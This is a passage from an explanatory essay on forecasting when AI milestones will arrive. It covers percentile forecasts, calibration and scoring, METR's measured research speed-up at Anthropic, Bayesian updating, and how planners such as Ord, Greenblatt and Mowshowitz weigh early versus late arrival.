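The two-point sentence works well for Adamczewski's own figures because his median, 2073, is close to the middle of the range. It would work badly for Lifland's figures. "Unlikely (10%) by June 2027, but very likely (90%) by October 2070" is accurate, but few readers would guess from it that Lifland saw an even chance by January 2030. A forecast with such a long late tail needs the median as well.

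Toby Ord also objects to forecasts that give a single year. He thinks most people treat a named year as a deadline, after which they may complain that the event hasn't happened. He also thinks some public disagreements about timelines come from people describing different parts of similar forecasts. For example, one person stresses that AI could transform the world within a few years and another stresses that it will more likely take ten or twenty, but both statements can be true of the same distribution.

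A reader who replied to Ord accepted the case for distributions but doubted they would work in conversation. The reader had tried telling people that transformative AI could well arrive between 2030 and 2040, and most found this too vague to be useful. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule it out before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. Another reader proposed giving the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, as American universities do for the test scores of the students they admit. The first reader replied that for more than 90% of people, three numbers would be even more confusing than two.

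The comparison with test scores is imperfect because a university's 25th percentile describes many students, a quarter of whom scored below it, while a milestone has only one arrival date. People who understand the university's figures may still not know what a 25th percentile means for a single event. Ord's sentence avoids statistics, but "can't rule it out" could mean a 2% chance or a 40% chance.

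The 90% figure is the reader's guess, and some evidence suggests otherwise. Joslyn and Savelli report that numerical probabilities improve decisions and trust as much for people with only a high-school education as for graduates. However, the forecasts in those experiments were simpler than a set of three percentiles. The objection is therefore reasonable for a bare list such as "2027, 2030, 2070", which leaves listeners to work out what each number means, but weaker for a sentence that gives a probability for each date.

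In a headline or a short conversation, "an even chance by 2030" takes only a few more words than "2030" and is much harder to mistake for a deadline. With more room, a reporter could describe Lifland's forecast like this:

> In August 2026, forecaster Eli Lifland estimated when AI would become more valuable to a top AI company than all its human programmers, assuming nobody deliberately slows AI down. He gave a 10% chance that this happens by June 2027, a 50% chance that it happens by January 2030, and a 10% chance that it happens after October 2070 or never.

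## How can a percentile forecast be shown right or wrong?

One outcome rarely shows that a percentile forecast was wrong. A milestone may arrive before its p10 just by chance. But if many milestones arrive before their p10s, the forecaster probably set the p10s too late.

### One milestone or twenty

Suppose one forecaster gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving by a certain date, and another gives it 30%. A reader who trusts them equally should lower their confidence in the first forecaster from 50% to 25% if the milestone arrives by then, and raise it to about 56% if it doesn't, so neither result is enough to show which forecaster is right.

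Suppose the first forecaster has published p10s for 20 milestones. If the p10s are sound and the milestones are independent, two should arrive before their p10 dates on average. The table compares this case with one in which every p10 is too late, so each milestone actually has a 30% chance of arriving before its p10 date.

| Milestones that arrive before their p10 | Chance if the p10s are sound | Chance if they are really p30s |
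|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 39% | 1% |
| 2 | 29% | 3% |
| 3 or 4 | 28% | 20% |
| 5 or more | 4% | 76% |

Five early arrivals out of 20 would therefore be strong evidence against the p10s, although each one alone would mean little.

AI milestones are not independent, however. The same chips, training methods and spending drive most of them, so they tend to arrive early or late together. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI progress is fast, in which case each milestone has a 30% chance of arriving before its p10 date. Otherwise, each has a 5% chance. The overall chance for each milestone is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%, so every p10 is correct. But the chance that five or more of the 20 arrive early is about 15%, almost four times as high as it would be if the milestones were independent.

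A standard formula converts correlated cases into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of milestones, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them in whether they arrive before their p10 dates. In this example ρ is about 0.11, so 20 milestones count as about six independent ones. If ρ were 0.5, they would count as about two.

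### Calibration and the pinball score

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the forecast probabilities imply. For a calibrated forecaster, about 10% of milestones arrive before their p10 dates, 50% before their medians and 90% before their p90s.

Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Someone who gave every milestone the same very wide distribution might be well calibrated overall, but their forecasts wouldn't distinguish easy milestones from hard ones. A count of early arrivals also gives the same weight to a milestone reached a week before its p10 as to one reached ten years before it.

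The pinball score avoids both problems by penalising each percentile according to how far it was from the actual date. For a p10, the penalty is:

- 0.9 × (p10 − arrival date) if the milestone arrives before the p10
- 0.1 × (arrival date − p10) if the milestone arrives after it

A lower total is better. For a p90 the two weights swap, and for a median both are 0.5.

Suppose ten milestones arrive after 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 years. One forecaster gave each a p10 of two years, and another gave each a p10 of four years.

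| Arrival | Penalty for a p10 of 2 years | Penalty for a p10 of 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| After 2 years | 0 | 1.8 |
| After 3 years | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| After 4 years | 0.2 | 0 |
| After 10 years | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Total for all ten milestones | 4.5 | 7.5 |

The later p10 gets a slightly lower penalty on each milestone that takes four years or more, but its higher penalties on three early arrivals outweigh this. Moving a p10 one year later adds 0.9 to the penalty for each milestone that has already arrived and subtracts 0.1 for each that hasn't. These effects balance when one milestone in ten has arrived, so forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating the p10 they believe.

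The score needs an arrival date, but some milestones may never arrive. Scorers can set a cut-off date and treat any milestone not reached by then as arriving on that date. Or they can score the probabilities for fixed years, as LEAP does with its squared-error rule.

### What METR found at Anthropic

In November 2026, a measurement at one company was an unusually hard test of the AI Futures Project's August forecasts. From August to October, a small METR team had studied how fast Anthropic was improving its AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team reviewed data on released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

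The main public measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra 0.9, or roughly 0.7. Adding this to the earlier rate of 1 gives the 1.7-fold AI-driven speed-up that Lifland and colleagues derived from the findings.

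That figure is uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave an overall acceleration of 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. The benchmarks also consist largely of tasks with clear answers, which may not represent research as a whole. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders can't check the rest of the case.

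### How far should trust in the model fall?

We can use Bayes' rule to work out how much less to trust the August model after a result that had a probability below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version.

Suppose a reader was 80% confident in August that the model was sound, meaning that its probabilities could be taken at face value. If it wasn't, the reader would have given the November result a 40% chance. Using 4% for the model, the reader's new confidence is

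(0.80 × 0.04) / (0.80 × 0.04 + 0.20 × 0.40) = 0.032 / 0.112 ≈ 29%

A reader who thought the model had an 80% chance of being sound would now put that chance below 50%, but the size of the drop depends on the other assumptions.

| Change to the example | Confidence after the result |
|---|---|
| No change | 29% |
| The alternative gave the result 10%, not 40% | 62% |
| The reader began 95% confident, not 80% | 66% |
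| METR had a 10% chance of reporting this speed-up if the true one was lower | 54% |

The last row matters most, given the range of METR's estimates. The calculation assumes that METR would certainly have detected a real speed-up of this size, and that the 10% chance of a false report applies whichever model is right. Under these assumptions, someone who fully trusted the August model would consider a false report more likely than a real speed-up.

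The 40% is also easy to inflate in hindsight. An alternative invented after November could assign the result a probability of 100%, which would cut confidence to 14%, but nobody had to defend that alternative in August. A fair test uses a rival forecast made before the result was known.

Even a sound model will get some predictions wrong if it makes many. With ten independent predictions that each have a 4% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 34%. The November result is harder to excuse this way because the speed-up from AI is central to the model, turning slow progress into fast progress in the simulated futures.

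### Keeping only the runs that match

Lifland and colleagues also made a new forecast from the model's existing input ranges, using only the runs that matched the estimated speed-up. If Kokotajlo's August version were run 10,000 times, fewer than 400 runs would match.

The nine-run model of Automated Coder shows how such a filter works. Its runs start in August 2026 with engineers working twice as fast as they would without AI. By November, that speed-up would reach 3-fold in the runs where AI's contribution doubles every three months, 2.5-fold where it doubles every five months, and 2.3-fold where it doubles every eight. If a survey that November measured a 3-fold speed-up, only the three fastest-growing runs would remain. The median would move from May 2028 to September 2027, with no change to the input ranges.

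Lifland and colleagues compared the filtered model's median for Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) with dates from several simpler methods.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Model runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in AI's research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in AI's effect on software research per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
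| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up that employees report | Mid-2028 |

The filtered model gives the earliest date for two reasons. In its median surviving run, AI already matches the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. The model also lets further automation speed up progress, which most of the simpler methods leave out.

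The dates became later when the forecasters also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, because this removed many of the steepest runs. The February 2027 date therefore depends heavily on how quickly the speed-up was growing, which a single measurement can't show.

Filtering also assumes that the model is sound. It finds the simulated futures that fit the evidence but gives no weight to futures the model can't produce. A reader whose confidence in the model has fallen to 29% should give the filtered dates only partial weight and consider what else could explain the speed-up. The simpler methods help a little, but they rely largely on data from the same company, so they could all be wrong for the same reason.

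### Did people update too far?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must have made Anthropic's researchers far more than twice as productive to account for the 1.7-fold figure. Training compute was still growing at roughly its old rate, so all the extra progress had to come from better algorithms, which would have to improve two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, doubling the pace of discovery takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brought Cotra's estimate to about tenfold. Informal polls of Anthropic's staff gave about twelvefold.

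Karthik Tadepalli first accepted this reasoning but later came to doubt it. Tadepalli calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median researcher said they would give up about 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Under the same assumptions, that implies a speed-up of only about 1.3-fold for each researcher and about 1.1-fold for AI progress overall.

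The comparison is weaker than it looks because OpenAI's question measured the advantage over an older AI, not over having no AI. OpenAI and Anthropic may also differ. The comparison still shows how much a self-reported multiple can depend on the wording of the question.

Tadepalli's objection about computing power is stronger. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in the power used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to run more experiments. In a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, doubling experimental computing power relative to its trend speeds up overall progress 1.24-fold with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli expects experiments and AI contributed about equally. If so, each would account for about a 1.4-fold speed-up, since 1.4 × 1.4 is roughly 1.9. A 1.4-fold speed-up must have been more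 likely under the August model than a 1.7-fold one, so the result would be less surprising and trust in the model should fall less.

Google DeepMind's recovery is another reason for doubt. Its latest models had largely caught up with OpenAI's and Anthropic's on public benchmarks, although its reported research automation looked closer to OpenAI's than to Anthropic's. Tadepalli argues that the recovery would be hard to explain if AI assistance already decided who led the field.

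Tom Davidson, who built the takeoff model described earlier, disagrees about how far to update. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that METR's findings, if they are right, clearly justify a strong shift towards earlier automation of AI research, because they suggest that full automation is closer than Davidson had thought and that AI is approaching it faster. Davidson updates only moderately on whether progress would then keep accelerating to superintelligence. Tadepalli thinks the findings provide no evidence about the step from SAR to TED-AI.

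Some of the news was also already public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold about six weeks earlier, when it released Claude Opus 5.5. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold for the year. Anyone who had followed Anthropic's earlier estimate closely would have partly revised their forecast in September and had less reason to revise it in November.

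Tadepalli's objections justify a smaller update, particularly for TED-AI, but not a return to the August dates. Even a 1.4-fold contribution from AI itself would be above Greenblatt's range. The case for SAR in 2027 depends more on the 1.7 figure, and a second investigation at another company would test it better than another analysis of the same data.

### Cotra's forecast of time horizons

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast what METR's longest 50% time horizon on software tasks would be at the end of the year. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours, her median 24 hours and her 80th percentile about 40 hours. The record at the time was about five hours. The trend since 2019 pointed to slightly less than 20 hours by December, and Cotra added a few hours because recent growth looked faster.

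Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In February, Cotra concluded in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* that the forecast was much too low, and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. Even at METR's recent doubling time of about 131 days, a 12-hour horizon in February would grow to about 60 hours ten months later, well above the forecast's 80th percentile.

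These percentiles describe a quantity on a fixed date, so faster progress corresponds to a higher percentile. Cotra's 80th percentile of 40 hours means that Cotra saw a 20% chance of a longer horizon by the end of 2026. The end of 2026 was therefore Cotra's 20th-percentile date for a 40-hour horizon. A result above 40 hours would be a poor reason by itself to distrust the forecaster.

It may also be impossible to say exactly what the result was, because AI can become too capable for the test to measure well. METR's task collection had too few long tasks to measure such long horizons well. It had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the model's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which extends below Cotra's 20th percentile and above the 80th.

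In the same set of predictions, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. Some other forecasters thought this was too high. By early December it had not happened, but Cotra had also thought it unlikely, so this is only weak evidence about who was right.

### AI and the Millennium Prize Problems

In 2025, LEAP asked experts when AI would substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematical problems chosen in 2000, each with a $1 million prize. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040. The most optimistic quarter gave at least 81%, and the most pessimistic quarter gave 30% or less.

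Todd reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that OpenAI's AI solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), Levent Alpöge released a proof of a second, the Riemann hypothesis, on 20 November, found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which computers check proofs, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

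A 60% chance by 2040 does not rule out success in 2026, so the date alone can't refute the forecast. To judge how surprising it was, we need the chance that the experts gave to success by November 2026. A rough estimate assumes that the chance of success stays the same each year until it happens. If the median expert answered in September 2025, then

chance by November 2026 ≈ 1 − 0.4^(1.2 / 15.3) ≈ 7%

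The exponent is the 1.2 years that had passed divided by the 15.3 years to the end of 2040, and 0.4 is the chance that AI would not have helped by then. The same method allows a comparison with two other forecasts that Todd gives, one from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers and the other a personal forecast made for LEAP.

| Forecast | Stated chance | Rough chance by November 2026 |
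|---|---|---|
| LEAP, upper quartile of experts | 81% by 2040 | 12% |
| LEAP, median expert | 60% by 2040 | 7% |
| LEAP, lower quartile of experts | 30% by 2040 | 3% |
| AI researchers, median | 50% by about 2054 | 4% |
| Benjamin Todd | 7% by December 2027 | 4% |

The researchers considered AI solving an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem, which is slightly different from AI helping to solve one. Many forecasters probably expected AI to become more capable over time. If so, the probabilities they gave for 2026 were lower than the table suggests.

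On these estimates, success came before most experts' p10. But five forecasts that fail on the same event should not be counted as five independent failures, because the forecasters had seen similar evidence and could easily have shared a mistake. Todd had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need new ideas. Anyone who made the same assumption would have been wrong about all the Millennium Prize Problems at once.

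### Does a run of early arrivals show that p10s are too late?

Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with forecasts by several groups. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it somewhat less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
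|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

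All four outcomes beat the median forecast. If the medians were sound and the outcomes independent, the chance of this would be 0.5^4, or about 6%. But this tests only the medians, which half of all outcomes should beat. Testing a p10 requires counting how many outcomes reached the most extreme tenth of the forecast.

Three of the five outcomes in Todd's formal LEAP forecasts fell inside the forecast ranges, and the other two came much earlier than the ranges allowed. If these were 80% intervals, with a 10% chance that each outcome would come too early, two or more of the five would come too early about 8% of the time. The two misses are therefore weaker evidence against the forecasts than their size might suggest.

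The fast misses also had a common cause. In early 2025, forecasters couldn't tell whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last or return to the older trend. Todd often forecast something halfway between the two. If a forecaster gave each trend an even chance and put the medians between them, there would be a 50% chance that the faster trend continued and almost every outcome beat its median, even if the forecaster had judged the evidence well.

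Scoring only the milestones that have arrived also skews the results toward fast outcomes. Suppose a forecaster puts the p10 for each of 20 milestones in 2030, and three of them arrive in 2026. A critic who scored only those three would find that all of them arrived before their p10s, but would leave out the 17 that haven't arrived.

A fairer method adds up the probabilities the forecaster gave to each milestone arriving by today. If ten milestones had a 5% chance each and another ten had a 15% chance each, the forecaster expected 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 arrivals so far. Two arrivals would be about right, whether or not they arrived before their p10 dates, but six would cast doubt on the forecast.

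Some predictions from the same period overestimated progress. Respondents to one survey expected AI to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified, another coding benchmark, by the end of 2025, but the best score was 81%. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by late 2026.

The record is therefore good evidence that in 2025 many forecasters set their early dates for benchmark scores and mathematics too late. It is weaker evidence about current p10s, because many forecasters have since moved their dates. Moving every new p10 earlier by the size of the old errors might correct for the same mistake twice.

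### When the answer is decades away or never comes

Scoring is harder when the median is decades away. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 forecasters about long-run risks and about when an AI would pass a demanding set of tests in conversation, general knowledge, coding and a video game. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the superforecasters' median as 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. Their p5 is therefore 2035. An earlier arrival would count against them, but testing a 5% claim would take many forecasts of this kind.

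The organisers used reciprocal scoring to reward accuracy on these questions without waiting for the outcomes. Forecasters score well by predicting the forecasts of other skilled forecasters, which encourages them to take the questions seriously. But if they all share a blind spot, they score well by making the same mistake.

Inconsistent answers can reveal a problem before the outcome is known. In a survey after the tournament, about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070, but about 38% agreed that it would arise by the end of 2072. Two extra years can hardly explain the difference, so at least some of the answers didn't reflect a settled probability.

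We may never be able to score a conditional forecast, because its condition may not be met. The November forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, so if governments impose a pause in early 2027 and SAR doesn't arrive that year, the forecast is neither right nor wrong.

An unconditional forecast avoids this, but it requires predicting politics. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) checks Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* and finds that its technical predictions held up much better than its political and cultural ones. Good calibration on AI capabilities is therefore a poor guide to how well someone can predict a pause.

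### Why grading a scenario's pace is different

AI 2027 describes one sequence of events, without percentiles. Lifland told AXRP that the authors accepted a lower chance of being right in exchange for detail, which is more useful than vague statements for thinking a future through, even when a particular detail is unlikely. In a scenario with hundreds of details, some will certainly be wrong, so there is little point in asking whether the whole scenario came true.

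Lifland and Kokotajlo instead compared the pace of real progress with the scenario's. If the scenario has AI reaching a level in ten months and it actually takes 15, progress is at 67% of the scenario's pace. They calculated this ratio for each quantitative prediction and combined the results, which gave the 65% for 2025 and the later figures of 75% and 70–90%.

The grade depends on how one combines the predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo got between 58% and 66% when they averaged over categories. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they thought this was a worse indicator. Results also differed widely between categories. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario, while its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late.

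For time horizons, even which forecast to compare progress against was uncertain. Progress was at 104% of the pace of a central run of the April 2025 model, but only 66% of the pace of the originally published curve, which contained an error.

If the scenario was at about the 20th percentile for arrival dates, as Scott Alexander suggested, there was about an 80% chance that reality would turn out slower. A scenario could also match events closely for two years even if its authors' p10 and p90 were badly wrong. Testing the authors' calibration therefore requires the percentiles they published separately.

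The same scenario can also be behind events on one measure and ahead of them on another. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the AI-driven speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Later that month, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the scenario with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI for their own research. At an 80% success rate, the scenario's time horizon was more than 100 times as long as the one Naam derived from either company's data.

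## How much should a 10% chance count in planning?

A 10% chance justifies preparing for a milestone when the preparation costs less than a tenth of the loss it would prevent. A planner can prepare without expecting the milestone by the p10 date, just as a household can buy a smoke alarm without expecting a fire.

Weather forecasters use a rule of this kind, called the cost-loss model. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) gives the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the damage bad weather would do, which is worth taking whenever the chance of bad weather exceeds 10%. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, uses the same rule to judge how useful a forecast is to different people, from those who should act on a small chance of severe weather to those who should wait until it is almost certain.

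The simplest version of the rule assumes that the precaution prevents the whole loss. Preparing for AI would rarely do that, so the calculation must also include the share of the loss that preparing prevents.

### When preparing for the p10 date pays

Suppose a government agency reads Lifland's August 2026 forecast, which gives Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027. The agency runs old software and fears that attackers will use AI that capable to break in. It has to replace the software at some point, but doing so now costs $2 million more than waiting until June. If the milestone arrives before then and the agency hasn't replaced the software, it will lose $50 million. Replacing the software now would prevent 60% of that loss.

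expected saving = 0.10 × $50 million × 0.6 = $3 million

On average, acting now saves $1 million more than it costs. There is still a 90% chance that Automated Coder doesn't arrive by June and the agency has spent $2 million for nothing, but that wouldn't show that the decision was wrong.

Changing one input can reverse the decision. Acting now is worthwhile if the probability of early arrival is higher than the break-even chance in the table, which is the extra cost of acting now divided by the loss it would prevent.

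| Change to the example | Expected saving | Extra cost | Break-even chance | Act now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3 million | $2 million | 7% | Yes |
| The loss is $20 million | $1.2 million | $2 million | 17% | No |
| Acting now costs $5 million more | $3 million | $5 million | 17% | No |
| Acting now prevents 30% of the loss | $1.5 million | $2 million | 13% | No |
| The loss is $500 million | $30 million | $2 million | 0.7% | Yes |

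The break-even chance also shows how exact the forecast has to be. In the original example, the agency should wait if the true chance is 5%, so it has good reason to look for a second forecast. If the loss is $500 million, the agency should act whether the chance is 1% or 20%.

The p10 gives the probability of the milestone, which may be higher than the probability of the harm. If only half of early arrivals would lead to an attack on this agency, the expected saving falls to $1.5 million, and waiting becomes the better choice. But an agency that could not survive a $50 million loss might reasonably pay more than the expected saving to avoid it.

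### Which percentile to plan for

The break-even chance determines which percentile matters to a planner. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) uses rain as an example. Someone who should act on a 10% chance of rain can look at the 90th percentile of the rainfall forecast and take precautions if it is above zero. For arrival dates, the same person would look at the p10 and prepare if that date falls before their next opportunity to act. Someone with a break-even chance of 50% would look at the median.

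People with identical beliefs can therefore make opposite plans. Lifland's forecast gave Automated Coder a 50% chance of arriving by January 2030. On that forecast, a bank with a break-even chance of 5% should be ready by then, while a company with a break-even chance of 70% should not pay to prepare for that date. Different forecasts can also lead to the same plan. Kokotajlo and Halstead had different medians but the same p10, January 2027, so the bank would have prepared for that date whichever forecast it trusted.

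### Ord's case for planning across the whole distribution

The agency had only one decision and one date to consider, but most people and organisations have to choose among projects that take different amounts of time, so they need to know more of the distribution than a single percentile. Toby Ord makes this case in his Forethought essay on broad timelines.

Ord describes the mayor of a town next to a volcano who hears that there is a 20% chance of an eruption next year, but carries on as if there will be none because experts consider that outcome credible too. Ord thinks many government ministers would treat uncertainty about AI the same way. He also rejects waiting until the date becomes clearer, because he expects the uncertainty to last until shortly before the events, when only crude responses will be possible.

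Ord's main example splits Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast for TED-AI by US presidential term: 28% for the current term, which ends in January 2029, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later. A government that planned only for the most likely term would ignore 65% of the probability. The terms also call for different plans. If AI transforms the world in 2028, Ord expects the president, leading companies and technologies to be mostly the same as today. By 2035, a market crash may have removed some of those companies, China may have overtaken the US in chips, and high unemployment may have changed which regulations voters will accept. A plan that depends on good relations with the current head of one AI company is useful mainly in the 2028 case.

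The figures are now out of date. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028 if nobody deliberately slows AI development, so on their view the chance of it arriving during the current term should be higher than 28%. That changes how much weight each term deserves, but a planner still has to consider more than one.

Ord recommends that governments, academics and civil society hedge by giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify. How much more depends on what early work is worth. Suppose a foundation divides its budget between projects that help only if AI arrives early and projects that help only if it arrives late. Each kind has diminishing returns, so that four times the money achieves twice as much. If p is the chance of early arrival and k is how many times more valuable the early projects are when they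 are needed, the best share for them is

(pk)² / ((pk)² + (1 − p)²)

| Value of early projects, compared with late ones | Best share if early arrival has a 10% chance | Best share if it has a 28% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1% | 13% |
| 3 times | 10% | 58% |
| 5 times | 24% | 79% |
| 10 times | 55% | 94% |

The right share of the budget for a 10% chance can therefore be almost zero or more than half. If returns diminished faster, the shares would be less extreme.

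Ord worries that people who already work on AI risk may be betting on early AI rather than just hedging against it. He argues that the chance of early AI reduces the value of slow projects, such as founding a research field or completing a PhD, by less than these people assume. A book takes about five years to have a real impact, and Ord gives a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within that time. If the book is worthless when AI comes first and keeps its full value otherwise, it retains 80% of its expected value. The true figure is probably a little lower, because a book that starts to have an impact a month before transformative AI would not have time to do much. Even so, Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an impact, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for early AI.

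### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt accepted many of Ord's points, including the wide distribution, but replied that most people should still focus on short timelines. Greenblatt put the chance of full automation of AI research at perhaps 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five, and thought that work aimed at early arrival would achieve more for several reasons:

- Few people are working on the problem so far, so each additional person matters more.
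- Less will have changed by the time AI arrives, which makes it easier to design work that fits the circumstances.
- Early arrival is more dangerous, and Greenblatt thinks most kinds of work do more good when the danger is greater.
- People tend to think more practically about events that are close.

Greenblatt also expects work designed for early AI arrival to remain useful if AI arrives late, while work designed for late arrival often helps less if AI arrives early. If so, the foundation in the example should move even more of its budget to projects meant for early arrival.

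One reader doubted that such work does little harm if AI takes longer. This reader thought companies such as Anthropic have used the belief that AI is coming soon to justify building it themselves, which advances the whole field. Another reader replied that the discussion didn't seem aimed at employees of AI companies. But the objection also applies to outsiders who fund or support these companies for the same reason.

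### Do they disagree about probabilities or about leverage?

Ord and Greenblatt differ on both the probability of early arrival and the leverage of early work, meaning how much good the work does if AI arrives early. To see how much each matters, suppose someone must choose between a project that takes two and a half years and a better one that takes five, and that either is worthless if AI arrives before it is finished. The table shows how many times more valuable the five-year project must be to make it the better choice. It uses Ord's one-in-five chance of arrival within five years and assumes he would give an 8% chance of arrival within two and a half years, since his p10 is three years away.

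| Whose probabilities | All futures count equally | Arrival within 2.5 to 5 years counts triple |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's | 1.15 times | 1.45 times |
| Greenblatt's | 1.5 times | 2.5 times |

If we start from Ord's probabilities and equal leverage, switching to Greenblatt's probabilities raises the value the five-year project needs to win by about as much as tripling the leverage does. A five-year project that is twice as valuable loses only when both changes apply, and one that is four times as valuable wins in every case. Ord's remark that a person's best option is often several times better than the second best is therefore important to his argument. Someone whose options are closer in value has more reason to follow Greenblatt.

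Ord's and Greenblatt's probabilities may differ partly because they were forecasting different milestones. Ord's is AI that could take over the world, while Greenblatt's is full automation of AI research, which could come earlier. Since they wrote, the evidence from Anthropic has favoured higher probabilities for full automation of AI research. Lifland and colleagues now think SAR, a milestone close to Greenblatt's, will probably arrive in 2027.

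It is harder to settle whether efforts to reduce risk do more good if AI arrives early. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Its two authors estimate that if people avoid an AI takeover, the future would be 29% or 54% more valuable with full automation in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because a slower transition makes it harder for a few people to seize power. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

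The authors find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would meet this condition. They think that funders, who need time to find good uses for large sums, should focus on dates closer to 2035. For work on improving the future once people have avoided a takeover, they tentatively favour planning for AI to arrive even later. Greenblatt regards this work as the best argument for Ord's side, but doubts that it should take a large share of people's effort or that it has more leverage if AI comes late.

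These estimates have to be combined with the probability of each case. If someone considers the 2027 case half as likely as the 2035 case, the required risk reduction doubles, to between 2.6 and 3.1 points. If they consider it twice as likely, 0.6 to 0.8 points is enough. The authors also say they might have reached a different ranking on another day, so the note gives stronger evidence that leverage depends on the kind of work than that 2035 is the best year to plan for. It supports Greenblatt's advice for people who can contribute directly now, but not for most people.

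### Mowshowitz's two-sided test

In November 2026, Mowshowitz proposed that a plan is bad if it assumes superintelligence will not arrive in 2027, or if it depends on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer.

A charity that saves everything for a training programme in 2030 fails the first part, and one that spends its entire reserve by the end of 2027 fails the second. A charity that spends heavily in 2027 but keeps enough to continue in 2028 could pass both.

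Ruling out early arrival and depending on it are about equally serious mistakes only if the chance of early arrival is close to 50%, as Mowshowitz thinks it is for SAR in 2027. If the chance were 10%, a plan that ruled out early arrival would fail one time in ten, while a plan that required it would fail nine times in ten. The stakes might still justify preparing for early arrival, but a plan that worked only in that case would be much harder to defend.

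If the test were applied to every project separately, it would also rule out Ord's book, which can't have much impact by 2027. It makes more sense to apply it to an organisation's work as a whole, because one team can prepare for 2027 while another works on something that will take until 2032. Even then, the requirement for 2027 is hard to meet. Mowshowitz has not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it in 2027, and he concludes that people need more time.

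### Two errors

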